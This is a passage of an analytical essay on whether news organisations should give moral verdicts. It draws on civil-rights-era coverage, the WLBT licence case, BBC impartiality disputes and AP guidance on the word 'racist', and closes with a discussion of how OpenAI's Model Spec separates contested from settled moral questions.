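Several newspapers have since examined their own archives and apologised. The earliest of the four apologies discussed here came from the *Lexington Herald-Leader* in Kentucky, after John Carroll, a former editor, joked in a speech that the paper should print a correction for having neglected the civil rights movement. It printed one on 4 July 2004, with a long report (excerpted in Lexington Herald-Leader, *A Newspaper That Missed the Civil Rights Movement*, 2004). Alabama's *Montgomery Advertiser* apologised in an editorial in 2018, on the day a national memorial to lynching victims opened in its city (Montgomery Advertiser, *Montgomery, AL newspaper editorial confession*). The Los Angeles Times (2020) and *The Kansas City Star* apologised after the police killing of George Floyd. The *Star*'s editor, Mike Fannin, described its project to a prize jury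 (The Kansas City Star, *Anthony Shadid Award for Journalism Ethics*, 2024).

| Newspaper | What it admitted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexington Herald-Leader*, 2004 | Managers of its two predecessor papers deliberately played down the local movement | The papers ignored sit-ins and marches or put them in small notices at the back |
| *Montgomery Advertiser*, 2018 | It presumed that lynching victims were guilty and wrote about them as less than human | It called Oliver Jackson, whom masked men shot in 1894, a born murderer |
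| *Los Angeles Times*, 2020 | White supremacy shaped the paper for at least its first 80 years, and its stories were largely for and about white people | A 1981 series on crime quoted police and prosecutors without scepticism |
| *The Kansas City Star*, 2020 | It disrespected and ignored Black residents, and its founder backed a developer of whites-only neighbourhoods | It covered a deadly flood in 1977 mainly as damage to an affluent shopping district |

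These admissions are mostly about bias and omission. The newspapers had seldom given opponents of segregation as much space as segregationists, so the editors weren't apologising for equal coverage. In *Newspaper apologizes for shameful coverage of lynchings*, an Associated Press story carried by Fox News, the *Advertiser*'s editor even appealed to the traditional norm, saying, "You're supposed to be non-biased."

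In Lexington the omission was a policy. A former editor there recalled that management believed "the less publicity it got, the quicker the problem would go away". Linda Blackford, who researched the apology, told Democracy Now!'s *Whiteout Mea Culpa* (2004) that the papers covered the biggest marches like a police report, with the arrests but not the reasons for marching. The papers never mentioned a 1959 sit-in by young people at a Lexington restaurant, which came before the famous one in Greensboro, North Carolina. Readers who knew only about the arrests would have had trouble seeing that there was a moral question.

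The Los Angeles Times failed partly because it lacked access to Watts, a largely Black district. It won a Pulitzer Prize for covering the 1965 uprising there, though its reporters and editors were nearly all white. In the streets it relied on Robert Richardson, a 24-year-old Black messenger from the advertising department, who phoned in what he saw. The paper made him a trainee, gave him almost no support, and lost him the next year. A follow-up article, "Police Brutality: State of Mind?", quoted officers without examining their claims and suggested that brutality had ended.

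Brian Lyman, a reporter at the *Advertiser*, read twenty years of the paper and told the podcast It's All Journalism that its attitude was "yes, lynching is bad but we don't want to do anything about it". So readers in Montgomery, like those in New York, could find disapproval of lynching in a paper that still presumed the victims guilty.

An apology is imperfect evidence, since the editors had no part in the old coverage and were writing when many readers wanted contrition. But they were criticizing their own institutions and had studied the old coverage. The *Star*'s staff spent hundreds of hours reading microfilm, including that of two Black newspapers, *The Call* and *The Sun*, to find out what their own paper had missed. Any editor in Kansas City could have made the same comparison at the time by subscribing to those two papers.

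### A newspaper that took no side on segregation

The Southern Education Reporting Service came closest to an experiment in withholding a moral verdict while avoiding the other two faults. On 17 May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A group of Southern editors and educators wanted a central source of facts about what happened next. Southern School News (1955) records that the Fund for the Advancement of Education, which the Ford Foundation financed, gave them $99,200. They opened an office in Nashville under C. A. McKnight, the editor of *The Charlotte News*. Their board included Thomas Waring, whose Charleston newspaper defended segregation, and Charles S. Johnson, the first Black president of Fisk University.

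From September 1954 the Service published *Southern School News*, a monthly with correspondents across 17 Southern and border states and the District of Columbia. Each state had its own page, and the reporters added no editorial comment, according to the Digital Library of Georgia's *Southern school news*. Its stated aim, in the first issue of Southern School News (1954), was to help school administrators find "practical and constructive solutions" by telling them what other communities had done. A school board in Tennessee could read how one in Missouri had merged its schools without having to agree with the decision. The Service described itself as "neither pro-segregation nor anti-segregation", as quoted by the Civil Rights Digital Library.

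Readers had sent in almost 10,000 requests by the time the first issue appeared. The president of a Unitarian women's group wrote that she would be moderating a desegregation panel and wanted to keep it to the facts, "and far as possible keep out prejudice and emotion". Extremists on both sides attacked the Service at first. Two years later, Time's *Tightrope* reported that one mail delivery had brought renewals from Herman Talmadge, a leading segregationist politician in Georgia, and Lillian Smith, a novelist who had long campaigned against segregation.

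Two subscriptions are only an anecdote, but they suggest that the paper would have done well on Stray's test, under which people on each side should find an answer fair. Approval from both sides doesn't prove that the paper was right, as Rosen would warn, but it does show that opponents could use the same facts. Those facts were less comfortable for segregationists. By the Service's own count, only about 1.2 percent of Black pupils in the eleven states of the old Confederacy attended school with white pupils in the 1963–64 school year. That number is a stronger criticism of nine years of Southern compliance than most editorials, and a segregationist couldn't easily dismiss it as propaganda when his own side subscribed to the source.

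The Service succeeded partly because it had chosen a narrow question. It counted schools and reported on lawsuits, but it did not cover what segregation did to a six-year-old child. Most desegregation had yet to happen when the board closed the newspaper in June 1965. The board still said in Southern School News' *This Is Last Issue Of SSN; Magazine To Succeed It* (1965) that the Service had substantially accomplished its original purpose, which was to inform people about desegregation.

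### How a rule of balance helped to remove a segregationist station

*Southern School News* chose to be neutral, whereas broadcasters had a legal duty of balance under the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949 and Congress approved in 1959. A station that aired one side of a controversial issue had to seek out the other side. It could still editorialise, and the rule did not require it to reach a correct moral conclusion.

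WLBT, an NBC affiliate in Jackson, Mississippi, ignored the rule for years. About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black, but it employed no Black staff and broadcast Sunday services only from a white church. In 1955 viewers complained that it had cut off a network programme on race relations featuring a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". In 1957 it broadcast a programme in favour of segregation and refused opponents time to reply. The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) lists these complaints. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Desegregation Drama* (2006) reports that the station also gave free airtime to the Citizens' Council, a segregationist organisation, and lobby space to a bookshop that displayed white supremacist literature.

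Medgar Evers, who led the NAACP's work in Mississippi, repeatedly asked for airtime to reply. *Changing Channels* (Mills, 2004) recounts that Evers finally got it on 20 May 1963. He told viewers that a Black man in Jackson knew that a Congolese could drive a locomotive, "but in Jackson he cannot drive a garbage truck". A gunman murdered Evers a few weeks later.

In 1964 Everett Parker, a minister who ran the United Church of Christ's communications office, trained white volunteers in Jackson to monitor a week of WLBT's programmes. His office, two Black leaders and a local church then asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. The FCC answered that only people who had an economic interest or whose signal a station disrupted had standing to object. It conceded that WLBT's fairness was in serious question, but argued that Jackson urgently needed a well-run station and renewed the licence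 for one year on condition that WLBT obey the fairness doctrine.

The appeals court reversed that decision in March 1966. Judge Warren Burger, later chief justice, wrote that responsible representatives of the audience could challenge a licence and that the FCC had to hold a hearing. He compared the commission to someone who sets a wolf to guard sheep and trusts it to reform (opinion reproduced on the legal website Syfert).

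At the hearing in 1967, the FCC's examiner treated the challengers as plaintiffs who had to prove their case. He called their week of monitoring "worthless". One viewer testified that the picture had vanished as a network programme showed a sit-in at the Woolworth's lunch counter in Jackson. She telephoned WLBT to ask whether it had cut the programme because of the sit-in, and the man who answered said yes. The examiner struck out the man's reply as hearsay, then found "not one iota of evidence" of deliberate cutting. The FCC renewed WLBT's licence again in 1968, by five votes to two.

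In his second opinion, from 1969, which Syfert also reproduces, Burger called this "a curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee". The law required the station to show that renewal served the public, so an examiner who left it to the viewers to prove otherwise was favouring the station. The court cancelled the licence and told the FCC to invite new applicants. An interim operator hired William Dilday, the first Black manager of a television station in the country, and in 1979 a majority-Black-owned group won the permanent licence. Aaron Henry, one of the original challengers, became its chairman.

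The Fairness Doctrine deserves only some of the credit for the cancellation of WLBT's license. The court cancelled the license, fourteen years after the first complaint, because the FCC had handled the hearing so badly. It never ruled that WLBT had broken the doctrine, and it left the owner free to reapply. But the doctrine gave viewers grounds to complain. Jackson's *Clarion-Ledger* greeted the 1963 March on Washington with the headline "Washington is clean again with Negro trash removed", and its readers had no comparable remedy because, as Burger noted, newspapers have no such public duties. In Jackson, it helped that people whom the station had excluded demanded *more* balance.

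The same rule also gave the station an excuse for not covering civil rights. Fred Beard, who managed WLBT during most of the complaints, testified that he hadn't aired an interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall because he would then have had to give time to the Citizens' Council. This explanation is hard to take at face value because he was already giving the Council free airtime. But an honest but timid manager might reason the same way and avoid the subject altogether.

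### Whether detached reporting helped the movement

In *The Race Beat*, the journalists Gene Roberts and Hank Klibanoff argue that news coverage did a great deal for civil rights once the white press began to take the subject seriously. They start from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who concluded in the 1940s that many Northerners "get shocked and shaken in their conscience when they learn the facts". If he was right, Black Americans needed publicity more than sympathetic editorials.

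Segregationists evidently feared publicity. When John Lewis, later a congressman, rode into Birmingham on an integrated bus in 1961, he felt fairly safe while he could see reporters through the windows. Then the police covered the windows with cardboard and newspaper. By 1964, officials in three Southern states had filed at least 17 libel suits against news organisations, and lawyers for *The New York Times* kept its reporters out of Alabama for most of two and a half years. Laurie Pritchett, the police chief of Albany, Georgia, ordered his officers to make mass arrests without violence because he understood that peaceful arrests made a dull story.

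Pritchett's success also shows a limit of this kind of reporting. Cameras could record a beating, but segregation did most of its harm less visibly, through jobs and schools. Protest leaders learned to demonstrate where the police were likely to attack them. In March 1965 ABC interrupted *Judgment at Nuremberg*, a film about Nazi judges, to show police attacking peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama. An accurate account of that attack damaged the attackers' cause, whatever the reporter's own views. So detached reporting helped most when the facts strongly favored one side and the public could see them, often because of the protesters' efforts.

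Calvert McCann, who photographed Lexington's protests as a schoolboy, is more doubtful about the influence of local coverage. He thinks more people might have joined the movement if the city's papers had covered it, but that the effect would have been small because those papers reflected what most white residents already believed.

National papers could also be detached and wrong. In 1956 *The New York Times* published a 50,000-word section on the South that found moderate progress toward integration and missed how close the region was to upheaval. Northern journalists spent much of their time with charming Southern moderates such as Harry Ashmore, the Arkansas editor who had also helped create *Southern School News*. Black reporters had understood the South better for years. In the 1940s Vincent Tubbs covered lynchings for the Baltimore *Afro-American*, which white editors weren't reading.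 He would leave the bus a town early, change into old clothes and hitchhike to the site.

The *Times* improved when it sent Claude Sitton, who did his own legwork and didn't rely on officials. His friend Ralph McGill, who ran the *Atlanta Constitution*, still complained of a "cult of objectivity". Roberts and Klibanoff (2006) explain what he meant in *On the Race Beat*. Even a newspaper with proof that the Citizens' Council had put economic pressure on Black people who signed petitions would wait for someone to make the accusation on the record, then print it beside the Council's denial. If the accuser exaggerated, readers got two falsehoods. McGill exempted Sitton from the complaint, so he was objecting to the habit of pairing quotations, not to checking facts.

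*And the Beat Goes On…*, The Nation's review of the book, goes further, concluding that the best reporting required journalists to throw out the rules of objectivity. It gives two examples. In the first, Philip Graham, publisher of *The Washington Post*, arranged a telephone call to urge federal action in Little Rock, which isn't reporting. In the second, a better example, CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for refusing to treat Southern mobs and nonviolent protesters as moral equals. Smith said the network believed that truth lay "somewhere between right and wrong". He was right about the mobs, and CBS's rule would have misled viewers even if every fact in the broadcast had been accurate.

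But five years later, Howard K. Smith told ABC's audience that what the United States was doing in Vietnam was "entirely good". He needed a reason to trust his judgment about Birmingham that wouldn't equally have justified trusting his judgment about Vietnam.

### Whose verdict the news would have carried

The best argument for keeping moral verdicts out of the news comes from Southern newspapers in the 1950s. Time's *Depth in Dixie* reported that all but a dozen of the region's 38 biggest dailies defended segregation in their editorials. Don Shoemaker, who then ran the Southern Education Reporting Service, said that their news pages still covered desegregation "straight down the line". He had an interest in saying so, and the papers in Jackson and Montgomery were clear exceptions. But if he was even partly right, separating news from opinion protected readers from their editors' moral views,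 and letting papers state what they saw as moral truths in the news would have produced more segregationist coverage.

The record therefore supports checking facts and seeking more sources much more strongly than it supports giving moral verdicts in the news columns. Wells overturned the standard account of lynching by asking questions that any reporter could have asked, and the newspapers' apologies mostly concern people whom reporters never asked. Even an editor with bad moral judgment can improve coverage by checking facts and seeking more sources, if he does so honestly. Few papers tried giving verdicts in their news columns, so there is little direct evidence on whether this would have changed readers' minds.

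Many defences of segregation rested on claims that a reporter could test, for example that Black Southerners were content or that their separate schools were equal. But some segregationists would have accepted all the facts and still held that white people were entitled to rule. A story that presented this view and its opposite as two respectable opinions about schooling would have had the fault that Smith saw at CBS. An editor had good grounds for treating the question as settled, because the segregationist view denied that Black people's interests counted equally, and few white editors would have accepted the same arrangement for their own children with the races reversed. Lynching was an even easier question, because killing a prisoner without trial was wrong even if he was guilty. The *Times* could have said so in its news columns while it was still finding out what had happened at the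 grocery.

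## How news organisations allow moral exceptions to impartiality

Reporters who promise to keep opinion out of the news still tell readers that somebody has done wrong. For *Custodians of Conscience*, Ettema and Glasser (1998) interviewed award-winning investigative reporters and analysed their stories to find out how they do this while denying any interest in questions of right and wrong. They conclude that the reporters turn moral claims into factual ones. A reporter finds a standard that the public already accepts and shows that an official fell short of it, instead of arguing that the official behaved badly.

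### Borrowed standards

The law is the most convenient standard. In 1977 *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the city's homicide detectives had beaten suspects and witnesses to get statements. The reporters, Jonathan Neumann and William Marimow, didn't need to argue that beating prisoners is wrong, because judges had already ruled dozens of the interrogations illegal.

Where no court has ruled, journalists may be able to judge conduct against a professional code. In the early 1980s Pam Zekman of the Chicago station WBBM-TV showed that the city's police were making their crime figures look better by dismissing genuine complaints. The FBI's rules let police class a complaint as "unfounded" only if an investigation shows that no crime took place, and Chicago's officers were using the label far more often than officers in other big cities.

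Reporters can also rely on the judgment of experts. A reporter investigating deaths at a nursing home can ask specialists in elderly care to read the records, then print their conclusion that the staff neglected the patients.

Common decency is the loosest standard. In 1982 Loretta Tofani of *The Washington Post* wrote a series about men raped in a Maryland county jail. Rape is a crime, but much of the series' force came from details about the victims, many of whom were still awaiting trial on charges such as shoplifting or drunk driving. These details could outrage readers without Tofani having to express outrage herself.

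Ettema and Glasser (2011) describe reporters who say they gather the facts first and only then write the story, as if facts were separate scientific observations. Ettema and Glasser think facts and values depend closely on each other. Zekman's story supports this view, since nobody would spend months counting unfounded complaints without already suspecting that the police were cheating the public.

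Borrowing a moral standard is honest when the standard is a good one and the reporter says where it comes from, but she also adopts its flaws. In Mississippi in the early 1960s, the police who arrested Black students at a lunch counter had state law on their side, and a reporter who asked only who had broken the law would have treated the students as the wrongdoers. Appealing to common decency wouldn't have helped gay people in 1967, when CBS found most Americans hostile to homosexuality. So borrowing lets reporters enforce their community's morals but gives them little help in questioning them. Ida B. Wells got further by holding white readers to a principle they already professed, that nobody should die for a crime without a trial.

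### The BBC's written exception

The BBC has a written exception to impartiality, because British broadcasters work under a rule of "due impartiality". Ofcom (2019), the broadcasting regulator, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Producers therefore don't have to represent every argument or give each side equal time, so the BBC could tell its journalists that they didn't need to invite climate change deniers.

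The BBC's current Editorial Guidelines, which took effect on 1 September 2025, moved the section on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy (Broadcast, *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*). Under the guidelines, programme-makers should reflect "all relevant strands of public debate" and challenge them "with consistent rigour", but impartiality requires judgement and doesn't mean "detachment from fundamental democratic values" (quoted in an academic's blog post, Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?*, 2025). An earlier edition, quoted in the New Statesman, had "fundamental democratic principles" and gave the right to vote, freedom of expression and the rule of law as examples.

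All three examples concern how a democracy governs itself. A presenter can therefore take for granted that elections should go ahead and that ministers should obey the courts. The examples don't mention racial equality, and the *New Statesman*'s writer asked what kind of society would leave respect for minorities off such a list. The words "such as" allow managers to add racial equality, but a presenter can't know in advance whether they will. OpenAI's Model Spec at least specifies the kind of wrong its exception covers, which is violations of fundamental human rights.

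### The Munchetty case

In 2019 the BBC had to decide whether to allow a moral exception to impartiality when covering Donald Trump. On 14 July Trump posted the tweets that Lowery uses as his example, telling a group of Democratic congresswomen to "go back" to the "places from which they came". Three days later Dan Walker and Naga Munchetty, the presenters of the morning programme *BBC Breakfast*, reported that the House of Representatives had condemned the comments as racist and that Trump denied being a racist. They played a clip of him, and Walker questioned a supporter who was working for his re-election.

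Munchetty then told her fellow presenter, Walker, that whenever people had told her, as a woman of colour, to go back to where she came from, it "was embedded in racism". She added that she wasn't accusing anyone of anything. Walker said she was "not giving an opinion" and asked how she felt. She said she was "absolutely furious" that a man in Trump's position thought it acceptable "to skirt the lines" with such language, and agreed with Walker that this made the language legitimate for others to use. When Walker said it felt like a thought-out strategy, Munchetty replied that doing it just to get attention wasn't enough, and ended by saying that she wasn't there to give her opinion.

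One viewer complained about both presenters, but by the third and last stage of the process the complaint concerned only Munchetty, according to the BBC. On 26 September the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit announced that it had partly upheld the complaint. It had no objection to her account of her own experience. *BBC defends ruling against Naga Munchetty's Trump remarks amid 'unease'* (Mayhew, 2019) reproduces a statement in which the BBC explained that its journalists may not give opinions about the person who made a remark or about his motives: "Those judgements are for the audience to make."

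Forty-four broadcasters and actors replied in an open letter that racism is not a valid opinion on which anyone should be impartial, as Press Gazette reported. The BBC said the signatories had misunderstood the guidelines. But on 27 September its executive committee told staff that "The BBC is not impartial on racism" and that racism "is not a matter for debate", in an email quoted by The Press and Journal. On 30 September, after more than 100 MPs had asked for a meeting, the director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the finding. He told staff that such judgements are often "finely balanced", that "racism is racism", and that he didn't think Munchetty's words justified even a partial finding against her.

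Hall may well have reached the right result, but his slogan doesn't answer the complaints unit's question, which was whether a news presenter may comment on why a president said something and what might follow. The unit accepted that racism is wrong, and a person can abhor racism and still think a presenter may not make such comments. The unit's own position has a weakness too. Walker had suggested on air that Trump's words were a strategy, but the complaint no longer concerned him by the time the unit ruled. Through this accident of process, the unit made a finding against the colleague who had answered his questions and none against him.

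Ofcom gave better reasons when it published its assessment on 7 October. It judged that Munchetty's experience of racism was not a matter of political controversy, so the rule against news presenters giving their views on such matters didn't apply to it. The argument over Trump's statements was a political controversy, but the programme had represented his side through the clip and the interview. Ofcom also considered the programme's informal style, Walker's direct questions and Munchetty's attempts to limit what she said, and concluded that the broadcast wouldn't have broken its rules.

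Ofcom usefully separates two cases that the BBC's emails did not distinguish. A broadcaster discussing "language widely understood as racist" needn't find someone to defend it. If a programme criticises the policies or actions of particular politicians, though, Ofcom would normally expect other viewpoints or some context. The phrase "widely understood" has the same weakness as common decency, because both depend on what most people already think.

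### The Associated Press and the word "racist"

Many American newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, so its guidance on the word "racist" can affect thousands of stories. The AP used to be wary of the word. John Daniszewski, its editor at large for standards, had told the Columbia Journalism Review that the agency would try "to say what was done" and let readers judge. On 29 March 2019, the AP told journalists to stop using "racially charged" and similar phrases as euphemisms for "racist" when "racist" is "truly applicable".

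The new entry permits journalists to use the word "racist" and explains how to decide when it applies. A journalist should start with the facts of the case and compare them with a definition. According to Poynter (2019), the entry applies "racist" and "racism" to hatred of a race, or to a claim that one race is superior to others. The journalist need not examine the speaker's motives, which the AP calls "a separate issue" in a passage quoted by HuffPost. If the word doesn't fit, the journalist can use a description such as "racially sensitive", one of the alternatives listed in The Hill's *Associated Press offers new guidance to media on ‘racially charged’ vs ‘racist’*. The AP also prefers labelling statements and actions to labelling people.

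Journalists have less reason to hesitate over calling a statement racist if they set the speaker's motive aside. The Fox News media critic Howard Kurtz argued that journalists shouldn't call Trump's tweets racist because he denied any racial intent. Martin Baron, whose *Washington Post* used the word, answered that the "go back" trope has deep roots in the history of American racism. Both views appear in CPB's *The R-Word Stakes a Claim in Public Media*. Baron has the better argument, because a phrase can have a public meaning whatever its user intends. Although he is a critic of "moral clarity", he could print the word by pointing to the phrase's history, much as Ettema and Glasser's reporters pointed to laws and codes.

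The AP itself was slower to apply its guidance. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the agency's main story on the tweets that July used "racist" only when attributing the word to someone else. The AP had left its reporters considerable discretion because, as The Journalist's Resource pointed out, it gave no specific advice on how to describe particular kinds of comment.

By 2021 the AP had extended the guidance with definitions of systemic, structural and institutional racism, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Masthead's *New Associated Press Stylebook released* (2026) lists further updates to the entries on race in the current 58th edition, published in 2026. They include a separate entry for Native Americans and Indigenous peoples, according to ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026).

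### A racist law and an unjust one

The AP's procedure is easy to apply to a tweet, which a reporter can quote, but harder to apply to a law, because legislators rarely write contempt for a race into the text. In 2013 North Carolina's legislature requested data on which voting methods people of different races used, then passed a law that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the main provisions, finding that they targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". The judges said they weren't accusing any legislator of racial hatred. They thought the legislative majority had wanted to weaken a group that mostly voted for the other party.

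Most people would call it racist to make voting harder for citizens singled out by race. Yet under the AP's 2019 wording, a careful reporter might have to say that the law was not racist, because the court had found neither hatred nor a claim of superiority. That seems wrong. The definitions that the AP added later fit better, since structural racism concerns how institutions disadvantage a racial group, whatever anyone in them feels. But readers will probably take "racist law" as a charge against the people who wrote it. The reporter would do best to write that the court found that the legislature had targeted Black voters, which is more damaging than the word "racist" and can be checked by the legislators' supporters.

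Now suppose a different state requires photo identification with no sign of targeting, and the rule mostly inconveniences poor people of every race. A critic might call this law unjust. The reporter has no definition to apply, because people who agree about how many voters lack identification and how little fraud there is can still disagree about how much inconvenience the state may impose to prevent fraud. The BBC's exception doesn't help either. The right to vote was the first example on its list, and both sides say they are defending it, one against needless obstacles and the other against fraudulent ballots. Ofcom's distinction gives a sensible result: a news programme should report the critic's charge and the government's answer.

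"Racist" is usually easier to justify in a news story than "unjust" because it names a particular kind of wrong, and evidence can show whether an act is of that kind. But it's still a moral word, since hardly anybody thinks a law can be racist and perfectly fair. An editor who prints "racist law" is therefore also telling readers that the law is unjust.

This difference means a newsroom can condemn a mildly harmful policy that singles out a race, but must stay neutral on a much more harmful one that falls on poor people generally. In March 2023 the BBC took the football presenter Gary Lineker, who wasn't a news journalist, off the air for several days after he tweeted that the government's asylum policy was "immeasurably cruel" and compared its language to that of 1930s Germany. Damazer (2023), in *Gary Lineker, the BBC and the impartiality conundrum*, found no clear agreement even on what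 impartiality means. Whether or not the BBC should have punished Lineker, cruelty to refugees could be as serious a wrong as a racist tweet, but there is less agreement about calling a border policy cruel.

A news story can call the laws of slavery "unjust" without quoting someone who disagrees, because any defence of them, like a defence of segregation, would deny that some people's interests count equally. Supporters of a law requiring voters to show photo identification, by contrast, can accept that everyone's vote matters equally. An editor therefore has to consider whether defending a policy would require denying that people's interests count equally, which a rule about the word "unjust" can't settle.

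### The BBC's disputes since 2025

In November 2025 the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after *The Daily Telegraph* reported a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's standards committee. The memo's best-known charge was that the programme *Panorama* had edited a speech by Trump so that he seemed to encourage the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. This charge concerned accuracy, so no moral exception to impartiality could excuse the edit. Prescott told a House of Commons committee that he strongly supported the BBC and had written the memo because problems were getting worse.

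Another of Prescott's complaints does concern which questions are open. He thought the BBC should also have commissioned an "equally aggressive" programme about Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. Jonathan Munro, a senior BBC news executive, rejected this, and a writer in Prospect sided with him, calling it a bizarre notion of equivalence. Munro was right if *Panorama* investigated Trump because he tried to stay in office after losing an election, since Harris had done nothing comparable. If she had, impartiality would require the BBC to investigate her just as hard. But if *Panorama* had mostly examined Trump's policies, Prescott's request would be much more reasonable.

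The BBC's complaints unit also ruled that month on the newsreader Martine Croxall, who had read out "pregnant people" and then changed it to "women" with a noticeable facial expression. The unit found that viewers could take the expression as a view on the controversy over transgender identity, and so treated that question as contested. The ruling resembles the one against Munchetty, but here the BBC's leaders had no settled moral position to appeal to. Like Munchetty's defenders, some of Croxall's defenders thought the presenter had only stated a fact. People on the other side thought her correction denied transgender people respect, so each side could ask for its own exception to impartiality.

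The finding about Croxall depended on how viewers might perceive her expression. Documentary magazine asks whether everyone's perception counts equally, and whether the BBC can hope to avoid every appearance of partiality. The BBC can't avoid every such appearance, because a viewer who thinks racism is acceptable may see bias in any presenter who assumes it's wrong. The BBC can use perceptions to judge what a presenter conveyed, but it still has to decide for itself whether the question was open to debate.

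### Whose politics an exception admits

Croxall's case shows why many journalists distrust exceptions altogether. Keith Woods, head of training and diversity at the American public broadcaster NPR, objected when his own newsroom called Trump's tweets racist. "Who decides where the line is that the president crossed?" he asked in *Report On Racism, But Ditch The Labels*. By his own moral standards, he wrote, people in public life had crossed that line decades earlier, so he wondered why the previous week's tweets hadn't been called racist too. He feared that journalists who made such judgements would become indistinguishable from the people arguing on cable television, and lose the credibility they need to expose racism. Yet Woods says he entered journalism to tear down a "spurious notion of objectivity" that protected white supremacy.

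Woods recommended reporting, quoting and adding context. For example, he wrote that Trump's words "mirror those of avowed racists and xenophobes" going back to the country's beginnings, and he called this history and not moral judgment. It's a good sentence for a news story because readers can check it, which makes the moral judgment easier to examine. But it still clearly conveys that judgment, and somebody had to decide that this history was the relevant context for the tweet.

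NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, considered the same worry in *'Racist,' Not 'Racially Charged'* (2019). She conceded that Democrats had embraced the word "racist" while most Republicans stayed silent, so NPR could seem to side with a party. She still thought the newsroom was justified in using it, because the word was accurate, reporters had explained the history of the phrase to listeners, and they had applied the word to the tweets rather than the man. Her main criticism was that NPR repeated it so often that it began to sound like piling on. NPR received about as many complaints as compliments, which she said was little evidence of what most listeners thought.

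Defenders of exceptions reply that a newsroom that allows none is also making a moral choice. An editor who forbids "racist" has to print something else, such as "racially charged", which implies that the matter is in doubt. A writer in Nieman Reports argued that newsrooms led mostly by people of colour wouldn't have agonised over the tweets. That is a guess, but it fits Munchetty's case, where the rule against opinions burdened her in a way it wouldn't have burdened a presenter who had never been told to "go back".

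The reply refutes the claim that a ban on moral words is neutral, but it doesn't show that editors will choose their exceptions well. Southern editors who considered segregation plainly right could have used the same argument. The objection is therefore strongest against exceptions announced after the fact, as when BBC managers decided, within days of a public outcry, that racism was outside the scope of impartiality. An editor can guard against her own politics by asking whether she would print the word if the parties were reversed, and by publishing her reasons so that readers can dispute them. Ofcom criticised the BBC for publishing neither the complaints unit's full reasoning nor Hall's. Ofcom did publish its own reasons, so a producer who disagrees about what is "widely understood as racist" can dispute the specific wording.

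## How the Model Spec separates contested from settled moral questions

The BBC's managers worked out their position on racism during a public row, whereas OpenAI wrote its position down in advance, in a section of its *Model Spec* (2025) headed "Assume an objective point of view". Unless otherwise dated, the quotations below come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

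### Sorting the question

OpenAI bases the rule on users' freedom to make up their own minds. A neighbouring section, "Don't have an agenda", forbids the assistant from steering users by manipulating them, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Newspapers more often defended neutrality as a way to win the trust of readers from every party. OpenAI's reason is stronger because it would still apply if balance won the assistant no trust.

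The assistant's first job is to decide what kind of question the user has asked.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| Personal preference | What do you think of anchovy ice cream? | Chat about it and respect the user's taste |
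| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance |
| Moral, about a fundamental human rights violation | Should slavery be legal? | Clearly state that it is wrong |
| Moral, with no ambiguity or valid opposing view | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Answer plainly |

Suppose a man whose mother has motor neurone disease asks whether euthanasia should be legal. The assistant could tell him that the Netherlands has allowed it under strict conditions since 2002, that most countries still forbid it, and that many religious traditions oppose it. These facts describe what people permit and believe, but they don't give him reasons for or against euthanasia. Under a later instruction to "present the strongest arguments for each position", the assistant should also explain that supporters appeal to a person's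 right to decide how they die, and that opponents fear old and disabled people will feel pressure to agree.

"Should euthanasia be legal?" and "Should slavery be legal?" differ by one noun, yet OpenAI wants them treated in opposite ways. A model therefore can't sort moral questions by their form. Sorting them requires some prior view of euthanasia and slavery, at least of which one decent people argue over.

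Some of OpenAI's other examples are harder to place in the table. For instance, when a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects a reply that recommends adoption on ethical grounds, because its "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with good reasons for choosing a breeder. The approved reply drops the recommendation but keeps the moral considerations, mentioning that adoption can save a life and reduce overpopulation.

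In the Model Spec, OpenAI approves a reply that begins "Absolutely!" when a user asks whether it's OK to celebrate Independence Day, and rejects one that dwells on the country's failings towards marginalised groups. Yet Americans have disagreed on this moral question since at least 1852, when Frederick Douglass asked what the holiday could mean to a slave. OpenAI labels the example as a request for reassurance, which probably explains its choice, since a user who wants reassurance isn't asking for a debate about American history. But the assistant has to infer what the user wants from one short sentence, and if it guesses wrong, it has taken a side on a contested question.

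### What counts as a fundamental human rights violation

OpenAI gives genocide and slavery as examples of fundamental human rights violations but doesn't define the category. Human rights documents alone don't define it either. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, forbids slavery in Article 4 and includes a right to paid holidays in Article 24. Few people would want an assistant to treat disputes about the two in the same way, so "fundamental" has to exclude many of the rights such documents list.

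The start of the Spec also lists harms that nobody may use OpenAI's models to commit, including genocide, war crimes, torture, human trafficking, forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance. The list governs what the models may help with, not what they may call wrong. Still, it would be strange if OpenAI considered an act too terrible to assist but regarded its wrongness as an open question.

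Even a precise list of rights would not fully separate contested questions from settled ones, because people on both sides of a contested question often claim a human right. On euthanasia, for example, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to private life covers a person's choice about how and when to die, but also that the right to life obliges states to protect vulnerable people from ending their lives hastily. A model that took a stance whenever somebody invoked human rights would have to take one on euthanasia, which OpenAI gives as an example of a question that calls for no stance.

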